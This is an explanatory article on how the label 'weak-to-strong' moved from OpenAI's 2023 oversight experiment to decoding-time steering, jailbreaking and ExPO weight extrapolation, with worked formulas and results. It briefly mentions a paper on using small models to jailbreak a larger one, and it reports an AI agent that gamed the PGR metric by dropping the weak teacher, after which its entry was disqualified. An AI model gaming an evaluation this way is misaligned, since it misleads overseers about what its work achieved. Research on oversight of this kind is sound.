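# How the label "weak-to-strong" spread from an alignment experiment to jailbreaking and inference-time guidance

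## The 2023 weak-to-strong experiment and how to recognise its reuse

AI researchers use the label "weak-to-strong" for several kinds of work in which a less capable language model affects what a more capable one does. The label became widely known in December 2023, when a team at OpenAI trained strong models on the answers of weak ones. The team meant this as a small-scale stand-in for the future problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Within months, the label appeared in the titles of papers about defeating the safety training of chatbots, extrapolating a model's weights, and steering a large model with small ones while it produces text. Some of these papers share neither a method nor a question with the OpenAI experiment, so the label alone does not show whether a paper continues that work.

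### Some basic terms

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin's (2026) textbook *Speech and Language Processing* uses the example "So long and thanks for", after which a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. Researchers often work with the logarithms of these probabilities, called log-probabilities, which here are about −0.82 and −1.11. The difference between two log-probabilities is the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities, so the gap of 0.29 means that the model gives "all" a probability a third higher than "the".

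Decoding is the process of choosing tokens one at a time from these probabilities. A program can always take the most likely token, or draw one at random in proportion to its probability. It then adds the token to the text, and the model computes new probabilities. The model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training, don't change during decoding. Putting worked examples in the prompt doesn't change them either. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, it changes only the context and the activity inside the network.

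Training changes a model's weights. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose. Alignment training is fine-tuning meant to make a model helpful and harmless, often using pairs of responses where people have picked the one they prefer. In a common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate reward model to predict those preferences, then train the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

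### What the OpenAI team did

RLHF works when people can tell a good response from a bad one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, were concerned with the case where they can't, for instance when a model writes a million lines of complicated code. No such model was available to study, so they put a small model in the place of the human supervisor. For each task they took three steps:

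1. They fine-tuned a small model on correct training labels and recorded its predictions on examples it had not seen. The small model is the weak supervisor, and its predictions, mistakes included, are the weak labels.
2. They fine-tuned a larger pretrained model, the strong student, on the weak labels.
3. They fine-tuned a strong model on correct labels for comparison. Its performance is the strong ceiling, a rough measure of everything the strong model could do on the task.

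The three scores give the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (strong student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of test questions right, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%. The student has closed 10 points of the 20-point gap between supervisor and ceiling, so PGR is 0.5. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0, and one that matches the ceiling scores 1. Without the ceiling, a researcher could see that the student had outperformed its supervisor but not how much of the student's ability the weak labels had failed to bring out.

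The experiment used pretrained-only models from the GPT-4 family, spanning seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. In the results, "GPT-2-level" refers to a small model in this series, not GPT-2 itself. The models had to answer yes-or-no questions converted from 22 language datasets, find the best move in chess puzzles, and predict human preferences between ChatGPT responses.

The students nearly always beat their supervisors, a result Burns and colleagues named weak-to-strong generalization. On the language datasets, GPT-4 trained on a GPT-2-level model's labels typically recovered about half of the performance gap. On chess, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, though it could pass 40% when supervisor and student were near in size. On the preference data used for reward modelling, it was usually around 10%. This low figure is a problem because reward modelling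 is the task closest to how developers align models in practice.

The best-known improvement was an auxiliary confidence loss. Plain fine-tuning pushes the student towards the weak label even where the label is wrong. The confidence loss replaces that target with a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × the student's own prediction, rounded to yes or no

The weight α rises from zero over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest, so the loss increasingly reinforces the student's own answers. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this loss raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. For the smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. A chain of intermediate models, each supervising the next larger one, worked better for chess. Neither approach solved the problem on the preference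 data.

The team thought a student could outperform the weak model that labelled its training data because pretraining had already given the student a good grasp of the task, which the labels only had to bring out. Two findings fit this explanation. Larger students agreed less than smaller ones with the supervisor's errors, although the training rewarded agreement. When the researchers wrote the weak label into every prompt, which made copying it trivial, the average PGR under plain fine-tuning fell to 0.002, from around 0.2 on the original tasks. The effect seems to depend on the weak model's mistakes being hard to copy.

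That dependence also weakens the analogy. A future model trained on vast amounts of human writing may be very good at predicting what a human supervisor would say, including the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues listed this as one of two main disanalogies. The other is that the pretraining data for their models probably included similar tasks performed at human level, whereas the data for a superhuman model may contain no examples of superhuman performance. *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* likewise starts from the gap between the experimental setup and the real goal of alignment.

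A smaller experiment in the original paper matters for later uses of the label because it used weak supervision without changing the strong model's weights. On seven of the language datasets, the team skipped fine-tuning and put five examples with weak labels in the strong model's prompt. For the largest models, this worked about as well as plain fine-tuning on weak labels, or better, though fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally worked best.

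### A problem, a result and a family of techniques

Some of the later confusion comes from the paper's own vocabulary. Burns and colleagues define the "weak-to-strong learning problem" broadly, as the question of how a weak supervisor can oversee a model much smarter than it. This covers both human supervision of superhuman systems and the experiment with small and large models, and it doesn't restrict the solution to fine-tuning on weak labels. The team suggested using their setup to compare different approaches to oversight. "Weak-to-strong generalization" is much narrower and refers only to a strong model outperforming the weak model whose labels it was trained on. An appendix also lists "weak-to-strong techniques" beside RLHF and adversarial training as things a developer might use to align a model.

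OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the announcement that accompanied the paper, leaned towards the broad reading. It presented a new research direction, on whether deep learning's generalization properties could help weak supervisors control strong models. OpenAI also released code and opened a $10 million grants programme for work on aligning superhuman AI, with particular interest in this direction. By early 2024, researchers whose methods used something weak to influence something strong had good reason to know the phrase and some freedom in how they applied it.

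People close to the subject mostly used the narrow sense. Jan Leike, a co-author of the paper, described it in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* as fine-tuning a large model so that it generalizes well from supervision less accurate than itself. Scalable oversight aims to help people judge AI output they could not judge unaided, for example by having models criticise each other's answers. Leike treated the two as complementary methods that developers could combine in many ways. Ansh made the same distinction in *Scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization*, writing that scalable oversight strengthens the supervisor, while weak-to-strong generalization gets the student to learn the right thing from a supervisor that stays weak.

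If the experiment is a model of the oversight problem, it is odd to list it among the solutions. In 2025, someone asked on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, whether weak-to-strong generalization is an alignment technique at all and, if so, what the technique consists of. Training on a weak model's labels is the problem the experiment sets up, and only an addition such as the confidence loss looks like a method. The only person who replied used the phrase for a research area and a phenomenon, and reserved "technique" for a proposal that specifies how people give demonstrations and how the student uses them. I found no better answer in the literature, where both usages continue.

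Both usages have continued. The forum essay *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025) calls it an approach to alignment "(and capabilities)" and compares it to distillation in reverse, since distillation normally trains a small model on a large one's output. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) instead treats the setup as a framework for testing alignment techniques, in which the small model stands in for the human who produces the data.

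Anthropic, another AI developer, also uses the broad sense. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to a team of AI agents in 2026 and allowed any method for drawing out the strong model's ability, "with or without leveraging generalization". The researchers kept the three-part comparison and PGR. Two of them had spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a chat-preference dataset and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, but a trial on a production model produced no statistically significant gain.

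### Five checks for later papers

With the phrase this elastic, a verdict on any later paper has to rest on what its authors did and wrote. Five checks cover the ground:

1. **Citation.** Do the authors cite the experiment? Burns and colleagues published it again in a 2024 conference proceedings, so the reference may carry either year. A missing citation is weak evidence in a paper that appeared only weeks after December 2023, and stronger evidence later on.
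2. **Claimed kinship.** Do the authors present their work as an instance or extension of the experiment? A passing mention among related work is not such a claim. Nor does the claim settle whether the two designs match.
3. **Training.** Does weak supervision train the strong model? The clear case is fine-tuning on weak labels. Weak labels in a prompt are a borderline case, since the 2023 paper included them as a side experiment.
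4. **Ceiling.** Do the authors compare the result with the same strong model trained on correct labels, or report PGR? Beating the weak model is a much easier standard to meet.
5. **Question.** Is the work about overseeing models more capable than their supervisors? A small model can also be useful because it is cheap to train or to run, and a paper about that saving has a different subject even if it has a weak model and a strong one in it.

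The answers can differ for the same paper, so a single yes or no would hide too much. One paper may cite the experiment and share its concern with oversight without training the strong model. Another may train a strong model on a weak one's output purely to save money. Training and the ceiling together make up the experiment's design. A paper that has neither of them and doesn't share the experiment's question has reused only the name, even if it cites the original prominently.

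*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) is easy to recognise as a reuse of the experiment by most criteria. It cites the experiment, is presented as a framework for the same problem and uses three of OpenAI's language benchmarks. The strong model trains only on weak labels that don't look likely to do harm, which modifies the original design but leaves it recognisable.

The agents' work at Anthropic meets all five checks, and it shows why a reported PGR can't replace the check on training. On a mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, so it dropped the weak teacher and had the strong model pick that answer every time. Anthropic disqualified the entry because the agent had obtained its PGR without any weak supervision.

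## How small models steered large ones before the name was applied

Several methods labeled "weak-to-strong" use small models to change which tokens a large model chooses during decoding. Researchers did this under other names before OpenAI's December 2023 paper. DExperts appeared in 2021, contrastive decoding in 2022 and emulated fine-tuning in October 2023. Proxy-tuning followed in January 2024. All four leave the large model's weights unchanged and adjust its scores for the possible next tokens. They differ in which models they use to make the adjustment and what it is for.

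### DExperts: two small models with opposite training

A language model first computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so only the differences between logits matter. A token's log-probability is its logit minus the same number for every token, so the sums below work with either logits or log-probabilities.

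In *DExperts* (2021), Liu, Sap and colleagues set out to keep a pretrained model from producing toxic text without retraining it, because retraining large models was becoming too expensive for most researchers. They fine-tuned two copies of GPT-2 on public comments. One copy, the expert, learned from comments that no annotator had marked as toxic. The other, the anti-expert, learned from comments that at least half the annotators had marked. At each step of decoding, the program combines these two with the untouched base model:

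score = base + α × (expert − anti-expert)

A token's score rises when the expert scores it higher than the anti-expert does, and falls when the expert scores it lower. The number α sets the strength of the steering and was 2 in the toxicity experiments.

The subtraction matters because a fine-tuned model learns more than the quality its trainers want. In a second application, the team trained one expert on positive film reviews and another on negative ones. Used alone, these models steered almost any text towards films. Because both had learned to write about films, subtracting one from the other cancels much of that tendency and leaves mostly the contrast between praise and complaint.

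In the main test, the base model, GPT-2 Large, wrote 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts. An automatic classifier rated at least one continuation as toxic for 52% of the prompts. With DExperts the figure was 12 to 13%, whether the two helpers were as large as the base model or much smaller, though the smallest helpers made the text somewhat less fluent. The method also worked on GPT-3 Ada, whose weights the researchers could not see. OpenAI's interface gave them only the 100 most likely tokens at each step, but adjusting those cut the rate from 52% to 11%. So small models were steering a larger one without changing its weights two and a half years before the 2023 experiment.

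The arithmetic goes back further, to machine translation. *Domain Differential Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2019) adapted translation models trained on one kind of text, such as law, to another, such as medicine, without translated examples of the second kind. To move from law to medicine, the method subtracted a legal language model's log-probabilities from a medical one's and added the difference to the translation model's. On German to English, this raised the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 13.6 to 16.4. Adding the medical language model alone gave only 13.7. Dou and colleagues reasoned that translation models and language models trained on the same kind of text behave similarly, so moving from law to medicine should change both in similar ways. Later methods depend on much the same assumption about small and large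 models, but the networks in this paper were similar in size.

### Contrastive decoding: the small model as a bad example

Contrastive decoding needs no fine-tuning at all. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, wanted long passages of generated text to stay coherent. If a program always looks for the most likely text, the result tends to be repetitive, while random sampling tends to wander off the subject. Small models have these faults to a greater degree than large ones, so the team subtracted a small "amateur" model from a large "expert":

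score = log-probability under the large model − log-probability under the small model

Used on its own, this formula gives low scores to correct tokens that the small model also predicts well. Once a text contains "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of about 99%, so the difference is close to zero and "orn" scores poorly. The formula can also give nonsense a high score. In one example, the large model gave an absurd token a probability of three in a billion, but the small model gave it a far lower one, so the token got the highest score. Li and colleagues therefore considered only tokens that the large model rated at least a tenth as likely as its most likely token. Without this rule, the output was barely usable.

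With the rule in place, human judges preferred the results to those of nucleus sampling, a standard method that draws at random from the most likely tokens, 2.6 times as often for coherence and 1.4 times as often for fluency. The text improved as the size gap between the two models grew, and got worse when the amateur was the larger one. However, a very simple amateur, based on counts of three-word sequences, made mistakes too crude to be useful. The method uses the small model's faults to steer the large model away from them, whereas in the 2023 experiment the strong model is trained on the weak model's answers.

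The method later proved useful for reasoning. O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, rewrote the score so that it starts from the large model and adds a correction:

score = large + β × (large − small)

They pointed out that this is the DExperts formula with the large model as both base and expert. The DExperts team had tried the same expression in 2021, with a toxic anti-expert in place of the amateur. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, subtracting a 1.5-billion-parameter model raised the accuracy of a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model from 51% to 57%. A 7-billion-parameter amateur lowered accuracy. Factual recall also fell by about two points on each of two tests.

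The abstract of this September 2023 paper describes the method as using a difference in likelihood between "strong and weak models". Researchers were evidently already calling large models strong and small ones weak before OpenAI's paper combined the words into a label. Contrastive decoding has kept its own name. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, uses that name for both the original technique and a variant that needs no separate amateur model.

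### Emulated fine-tuning: adding what tuning changed

The version that matters most for later work uses the same small model before and after fine-tuning. In *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) wanted to find out which abilities come from pretraining and which from fine-tuning. This required a way to combine the pretraining of a model of one size with the fine-tuning of a model of another.

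Their derivation starts from reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer trains a model to earn a high reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model. The best possible result multiplies the pretrained model's probability for each response by an amount that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. The same relation works in reverse. For any fine-tuned model, the change in log-probability between the untuned and the tuned version behaves like a reward that the training was maximizing. Mitchell and colleagues call this change the "behavior delta". It gives an identity that holds for any model:

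tuned = untuned + (tuned − untuned)

The useful step is to replace the first "untuned" with a larger pretrained model and keep the small pair in the brackets:

score = large + (small tuned − small untuned)

The program multiplies the large model's probability for each token by the ratio of the small tuned model's probability to the small untuned model's, then rescales the results to sum to 1. This is DExperts with α set to 1, using the small tuned model as the expert and the small untuned model as the anti-expert.

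The result only approximates fine-tuning the large model, because training might not have changed the large model in the same way as the small one. The program also rescales at every token, whereas the exact solution would require summing over all possible responses, and there are far too many to compute.

A small example with invented scores shows the arithmetic. A user asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born, and there are three candidates for the next token:

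| | "1955" | "Paris" | "He" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Small tuned model | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Small untuned model | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Tuned minus untuned | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Combined score | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The large model alone gives "Paris" a probability of about 24%, since e¹ / (e² + e¹ + e⁰) ≈ 0.24. The combined scores raise this to about 67%, since e² / (e¹ + e² + e⁰) ≈ 0.67. Fine-tuning taught the small model to answer a question about a place with a place, and the formula applies this to the large model's output.

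In that example, the large model and the small untuned model have identical scores, so the combination reproduces the small tuned model. The large model makes a difference when it has learned something that the small ones have not. If a wrong city, "Boston", replaces "He", the small untuned model might score the three tokens (2, 1, 1) and the small tuned model (1, 2, 2). Tuning has shifted the small model from years to cities, but it scores both cities equally. A large model with scores of (3, 2, 0) rates Paris well above Boston, but would most likely reply with the year. The combined scores are (2, 3, 1), and "Paris" again gets 67%. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate their method with a similar case, also about Yo-Yo Ma's birthplace.

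They tested it on three families of models, Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon, using 256 everyday requests and 256 questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and had GPT-4 grade the answers. Combining a large pretrained model with the behavior delta of a small pair, which they call up-scaling, achieved nearly 70% of the improvement in factual accuracy between the small tuned model and the large tuned one. The gain in helpfulness was smaller. The opposite combination, a small pretrained model with the behavior delta of a large pair, mostly improved helpfulness. This suggests that factual knowledge depends more on the scale of pretraining and helpfulness more on the scale of fine-tuning.

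The factuality figure depends on how well GPT-4 checked facts. In a separate test on 100 answers, GPT-4 and paid human annotators agreed only 61% of the time on whether an answer contained an error. The researchers examined 30 of the disagreements and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them. This suggests the human annotators were the weaker judges, but GPT-4 was still wrong in a fair number of cases.

Running three models for every token is slow, so the team had the small tuned model write several tokens ahead and the other two check the whole block at once. This made generation about 2.5 times as fast with identical output. It worked because the small tuned model usually chose the same token as the full combination, and the large model changed the choice at only a few points in each answer.

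### Proxy-tuning: the same formula as a substitute for training

In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) used the same formula to adapt large models without fine-tuning them directly. Many developers can't afford to fine-tune a very large model, and the owners of some models keep the weights private. Proxy-tuning requires only the large model's next-token scores and a pair of small models with the same token vocabulary. Lead author Alisa Liu had also led the work on DExperts, to which the paper credits the equation. Liu and colleagues cite the 2019 translation work as an earlier exploration of the idea and note that emulated fine-tuning applies the same equation. They add that the emulated fine-tuning team had used it mainly to separate the effects of pretraining and tuning, and had not measured it on existing benchmarks.

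In the main experiment, the small pair consisted of the 7-billion-parameter (7B) Llama 2 model and its chat version. The researchers used it to steer the untuned 13B and 70B models, then compared the results with the chat versions that Meta had trained directly at those sizes. They measured the share of the gap closed:

gap closed = (proxy-tuned − untuned) / (directly tuned − untuned)

All three scores here come from the large model, whereas PGR uses the weak supervisor's score as its baseline. Across five measures of instruction following, arithmetic, toxicity and truthfulness, proxy-tuning closed an average of 91.1% of the gap for the 13B model and 88.1% for the 70B model.

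Results varied widely around these averages. At 70B, proxy-tuning did almost as well as direct tuning on open-ended instructions, winning 88.0% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model, compared with 90.4% for the chat version. On school mathematics, it raised the untuned model's score from 9.6% to 32.0%, closing only about half the gap to the chat version's 51.8%. On open questions designed to attract common misconceptions, it scored 85.1% to the chat version's 79.6%, closing more than 100% of the gap and raising the average. Liu and colleagues suggest that direct fine-tuning may damage some of a model's knowledge, which steering from outside leaves intact.

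A model tuned for mathematics guided the 70B model better than the general chat model did. The 70B model's score rose to 54.4% with guidance from a 7B model trained on the benchmark's practice problems, compared with 67.9% when the researchers trained the 70B model on those problems directly.

Programming showed the limits of the approach. Steering the 13B model with a 7B model specialized in Python raised its score on one coding test from 33.7% to 65.7%. The small specialist scored 68.9% by itself, so anyone who already had it would have done better without the large model. Liu and colleagues explain this by rearranging the formula:

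score = small tuned + (large − small untuned)

The sum is the same, but the brackets now contain a contrast between a large and a small pretrained model, as in contrastive decoding. This arrangement can be read as a large model's general pretraining improving a small specialist, though it helped little with programming. "Weak-to-strong" fits only the first arrangement, which describes a pair of small models steering a large one.

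### What the authors called their methods

None of the four methods has "weak-to-strong" in its name. In a common notation, they look like this:

| Method | Score for each token | The authors' terms |
|---|---|---|
| DExperts (May 2021) | large + α × (small expert − small anti-expert) | decoding-time control, steering |
| Contrastive decoding (October 2022) | large − small | expert and amateur |
| Emulated fine-tuning (October 2023) | large + (small tuned − small untuned) | behavior delta, up-scaling |
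| Proxy-tuning (January 2024) | large + (small tuned − small untuned) | expert and anti-expert, decoding-time guidance |

Only proxy-tuning came after the 2023 experiment, and the August 2024 version of its paper cites Burns and colleagues in a case study on GPT-3.5, whose training data ended in September 2021. Liu and colleagues continued pretraining a 7B Llama 2 model on news articles retrieved for the test questions. They then used the difference between the updated and original small models to adjust GPT-3.5's choice among four answers. GPT-3.5's accuracy on questions about recent news rose from 54.2% to 56.5%, although the updated small model scored only 37.2%. Liu and colleagues call this "an instance of weak-to-strong generalization".

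The description fits loosely. A weaker model did improve a stronger one, but the researchers didn't train GPT-3.5 on the small model's answers and had no directly updated GPT-3.5 to use as an upper bound. They wanted to bring an outdated model up to date, which has little to do with overseeing a model more capable than its supervisor. The paper uses the phrase for this one result and presents the method as a whole as an extension of DExperts.

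### What the dates can and can't settle

Some later "weak-to-strong" methods add the difference between two small models' scores to the scores of a large one. This technique predates the 2023 experiment that introduced the label. The general formula was in print by May 2021. The version with a tuned and untuned pair appeared on 19 October 2023, eight weeks before OpenAI's paper, in work that used 7B models to steer a 70B one.

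There is also no sign of influence in the other direction. Burns and colleagues cite none of the three earlier methods. They placed their work among studies of learning from unreliable labels and of student models trained by teacher models, which fits an experiment about training. They may still have known about the decoding methods, but nothing in the paper depends on them.

The dates can't show why later authors chose the name. Some may have wanted a plain description of a small model helping a large one, while others may have hoped to benefit from the attention the OpenAI paper received. Authors could also take the mechanism from DExperts and the question from the 2023 experiment, for instance by asking whether steering with small models could help people oversee a very capable system. Their method would then derive partly from the experiment, even though its formula is older. Judging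 the origins of weak-to-strong search, which scores a large model's candidate texts with a small tuned and untuned pair, therefore requires looking at its authors' citations and stated aims as well as its arithmetic.

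## Jailbreaking and weight extrapolation: the name without the citation

Two papers from early 2024 had "weak-to-strong" in their original titles but don't cite OpenAI's 2023 experiment. One is about jailbreaking, getting a model to produce text that its safety training should prevent. The other introduces ExPO, a way to improve a model by doing arithmetic on its weights. Neither is about supervising a model more capable than its supervisor, so they share only the name with OpenAI's experiment.

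### The jailbreaking paper's references

*Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses small models to make a larger model produce harmful text. The first version went online in January 2024, less than seven weeks after OpenAI's paper. The final version appeared in July 2025 at ICML, the machine learning conference that had published OpenAI's paper a year earlier.

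Neither version cites Burns and colleagues. Timing is a weak explanation for the omission in January 2024. The authors could have finished most of their draft before OpenAI's paper came out, but an early version cites proxy-tuning, which was newer still. Timing can't explain the omission in July 2025, when they had had a year and a half to add a reference. Both versions cite earlier work on steering models during decoding, so the authors placed their paper in the line of research that runs from DExperts to proxy-tuning.

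Zhao and colleagues keep their code in a GitHub repository called "weak-to-strong", the same name as OpenAI's repository for the 2023 experiment. They may have had OpenAI's in mind, or they may just have shortened their paper's title.

### ExPO: moving the weights further in the same direction

Zheng, Wang and colleagues introduced ExPO, short for "model extrapolation", in *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (2024). When they posted the paper on 25 April 2024, its title was *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*. They wanted better-aligned models without the cost of more training.

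The method needs two checkpoints, or saved copies, of the same model. The earlier checkpoint dates from the end of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns from example answers. The later one has also had preference training, either through RLHF or through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. If θ₀ stands for all the weights of the SFT checkpoint and θ₁ for those of the preference-trained one, ExPO computes a third set:

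θ₂ = θ₁ + α(θ₁ − θ₀)

Suppose preference training moved one weight from 0.50 to 0.52. With α = 0.5, ExPO extends that change by half, moving the weight to 0.53, and likewise extends every other weight's change by half. This takes no further training, but a developer has to choose α. Zheng and colleagues tried several values and kept the one that produced the responses a reward model scored highest.

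The expression in brackets resembles the "tuned minus untuned" difference in emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning. Those methods work on token scores, whereas ExPO subtracts weights, which have to match one to one, so it can't add a small model's difference to a large model. But ExPO produces a single ordinary model that takes no more compute to run than the original, which Zheng and colleagues present as an advantage over methods that blend several models' predictions during decoding.

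ExPO grew out of research on averaging models. Writing γ for 1 + α turns the formula into a weighted combination of the two checkpoints:

θ₂ = (1 − γ)θ₀ + γθ₁

When γ is between 0 and 1, the formula blends the two checkpoints, which researchers call interpolation. ExPO uses values above 1, which move the model past the later checkpoint. According to the abstract of the 2024 workshop version, *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, the literature on model interpolation inspired the method.

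### Why going further might help

The argument treats alignment as a score, ω(θ), that depends on the weights. Nobody has a formula for this score, but a reward model's average rating can stand in for it. Over a short enough distance, a smooth function behaves almost like a straight line. This is the first-order approximation:

ω(θ₀ + γΔθ) ≈ ω(θ₀) + γ∇ω(θ₀)·Δθ

Here Δθ is θ₁ − θ₀, the change made by preference training. The gradient ∇ω(θ₀) describes how the score responds to small changes in each weight, and its product with Δθ gives the rate of improvement along the direction of training. Setting γ to 1 gives the score of the preference-trained model, so this product is roughly ω(θ₁) − ω(θ₀). That difference is positive if the training worked. Putting it back into the formula with γ = 1 + α gives a prediction for ExPO:

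ω(θ₂) ≈ ω(θ₁) + α[ω(θ₁) − ω(θ₀)]

If preference training raised the score by one point, moving half as far again should raise it by about another half point.

All this depends on the change in weights being small. Zheng and colleagues give three reasons to expect that it is. RLHF and DPO both penalize a model for moving far from its starting point. Developers also tend to use lower learning rates and fewer steps for preference training than for SFT. Finally, the researchers measured a distance of 0.036 between the weights of Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, before and after DPO, compared with 0.988 between its pretrained and SFT checkpoints.

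They also tested the straight-line assumption by blending the SFT and preference-trained checkpoints of several open models. The blends produced fluent text, and their scores rose steadily as γ went from 0 to 1. This is good evidence for the range between the two checkpoints but weaker evidence for the range beyond the later one, where ExPO operates, because the scores could start to fall there.

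The published scores allow a direct check of the prediction. In one experiment, a Zephyr model had a reward of 3.42 after SFT and 4.70 after a short period of DPO. With α = 2.5, the formula predicts 4.70 + 2.5 × 1.28 = 7.90. The measured reward was 6.95, so the reward rose, but by only about 70% of the gain a straight line would give. With even less DPO and α = 8, the gain was about 59% of the linear prediction. The approximation explains why some extrapolation should help but doesn't determine how much is safe, so the method needs a search for α.

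### Tests on partly trained models

The most controlled experiment used the training recipe for Zephyr, which has 478 steps of DPO. Zheng and colleagues trained versions with 10%, 20% and 40% of those steps, then applied ExPO to each and to the fully trained model. They evaluated the results on the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval 2.0. For each instruction, GPT-4 Turbo compares the model's answer with one from GPT-4, and the win rate is the average probability that it prefers the model's answer. A length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's tendency to prefer longer answers.

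| Share of DPO steps | Best α | Length-controlled win rate before ExPO | After ExPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.0 | 10.4% | 16.3% |
| 20% | 2.5 | 12.9% | 21.3% |
| 40% | 0.5 | 14.6% | 16.6% |
| 100% | 0.3 | 17.3% | 20.2% |

ExPO applied to a model with a fifth of the training beat the fully trained model by four points. Training the partly trained model and searching for α took about 3 GPU hours, while full training took about 12.

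Part of the improvement came from longer answers. On a separate set of 1,000 development instructions, the 20% model's average response grew from 294 to 567 tokens. Its AlpacaEval win rate rose by 14.2 points before correction for length and by 8.4 points after.

The comparison might also seem unfair to the ordinary models, because the researchers used the development instructions to choose α for ExPO but gave those models no benefit from them. For the May 2024 version of the paper, they tested this by training the 20% model on the development data, including the preference labels. This raised the model's reward on that data from 4.37 to 4.46, while ExPO raised it to 6.08.

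Oddly, the 20% model ended up better than the 40% model, even though the latter had seen more data. Zheng and colleagues suspected that longer training had taught the model to favor length for its own sake. To test this, they sorted the training pairs to start with those where the preferred response was much longer than the other. After 20% of the steps in this order, ExPO raised the reward only from 5.05 to 5.11. After 40%, it didn't help at all. This makes sense, since ExPO amplifies whatever preference training taught the model, including unwanted tendencies.

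### Tests on twelve existing models

The researchers then applied ExPO to twelve open models that other groups had already aligned, ranging from 1.8 to 70 billion parameters. Five had been trained with ordinary DPO, two with repeated rounds of DPO and five with RLHF. For each model, the researchers tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.5.

All twelve models improved on AlpacaEval 2.0. The largest gain in length-controlled win rate was 4.5 points, for the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model, which went from 21.2% to 25.7%. The smallest was 0.3 points, for a 1.8-billion-parameter InternLM2 model, and the median was about 2. Scores on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers to multi-turn questions from 1 to 10, also rose for every model, by between 0.02 and 0.37. For seven of the twelve, the best α was 0.5, the highest value tried, so higher values might have produced larger gains.

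These are modest but consistent improvements on tests of how much a judge likes a model's answers. Results on other abilities were mixed. On GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model fell from 67.3% to 59.6% with ExPO, while one version of Zephyr rose from 11.4% to 27.3%. The 70-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model lost about three points on GSM8K and gained about four on a test of truthfulness. Zheng and colleagues describe the losses as an "alignment tax", the common name for the decline in some abilities when developers train a model to be more helpful or harmless. They found that ExPO usually increased this tax.

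Further tests covered seven other preference-training algorithms, each applied to a Mistral and a Llama 3 model. ExPO raised the reward in 13 of the 14 cases, though by only 0.02 in one of them.

### Where extrapolation fails

ExPO works badly when the two checkpoints are far apart. Zheng and colleagues tried using a pretrained model as the starting point and its SFT version as the later checkpoint. This usually brought no improvement, and some of the resulting models broke down. They had trouble ending their answers or put formatting markers in the wrong places. SFT takes more and larger training steps than preference training and teaches a model the format of a conversation. The researchers think it also adds new knowledge. Extrapolating in a straight line from the pretrained model past the SFT checkpoint is therefore unreliable.

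Extrapolation also failed on Storm-7B, a model trained with three rounds of DPO, which collapsed even at α = 0.1. Both checkpoints were of the expected kind, so the type of training can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suspect that Storm-7B had overfitted to the reward model used in its training, that is, learned to satisfy that model's quirks. If so, moving further in the same direction would have made its answers worse.

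Too much training caused similar trouble in the Zephyr experiments. When the researchers trained on the 20% data for three epochs (full passes), no value of α they tried gave an improvement. Very large values of α also led to gibberish or answers that never ended, even in models that benefited from smaller values. The researchers recommend more careful strategies for models whose weights have changed a lot, such as using checkpoints from partway through training.

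### What "weak" and "strong" mean in ExPO

In the 2023 experiment, a weak model is less capable than a strong one, mainly because it is smaller and had less pretraining. In ExPO's original title, "weak" and "strong" refer to how well aligned the models are, and the models are the same size and share the same pretraining. "Weak-to-strong extrapolation" reasonably describes using two less aligned checkpoints to construct a better aligned one.

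Weight extrapolation involves no weak supervisor. The extrapolated model isn't trained, so it needs no labeled data. The preference-trained checkpoint did learn from labels, but in the Zephyr experiments these came from GPT-4, a far more capable model than the 7-billion-parameter one it supervised.

The comparison with full DPO training is a little like the experiment's strong ceiling, but its purpose is to show how much computing the shortcut saves. The partly and fully trained models learned from the same kind of labels. The fully trained model also isn't much of a ceiling, since the 20% model exceeded it.

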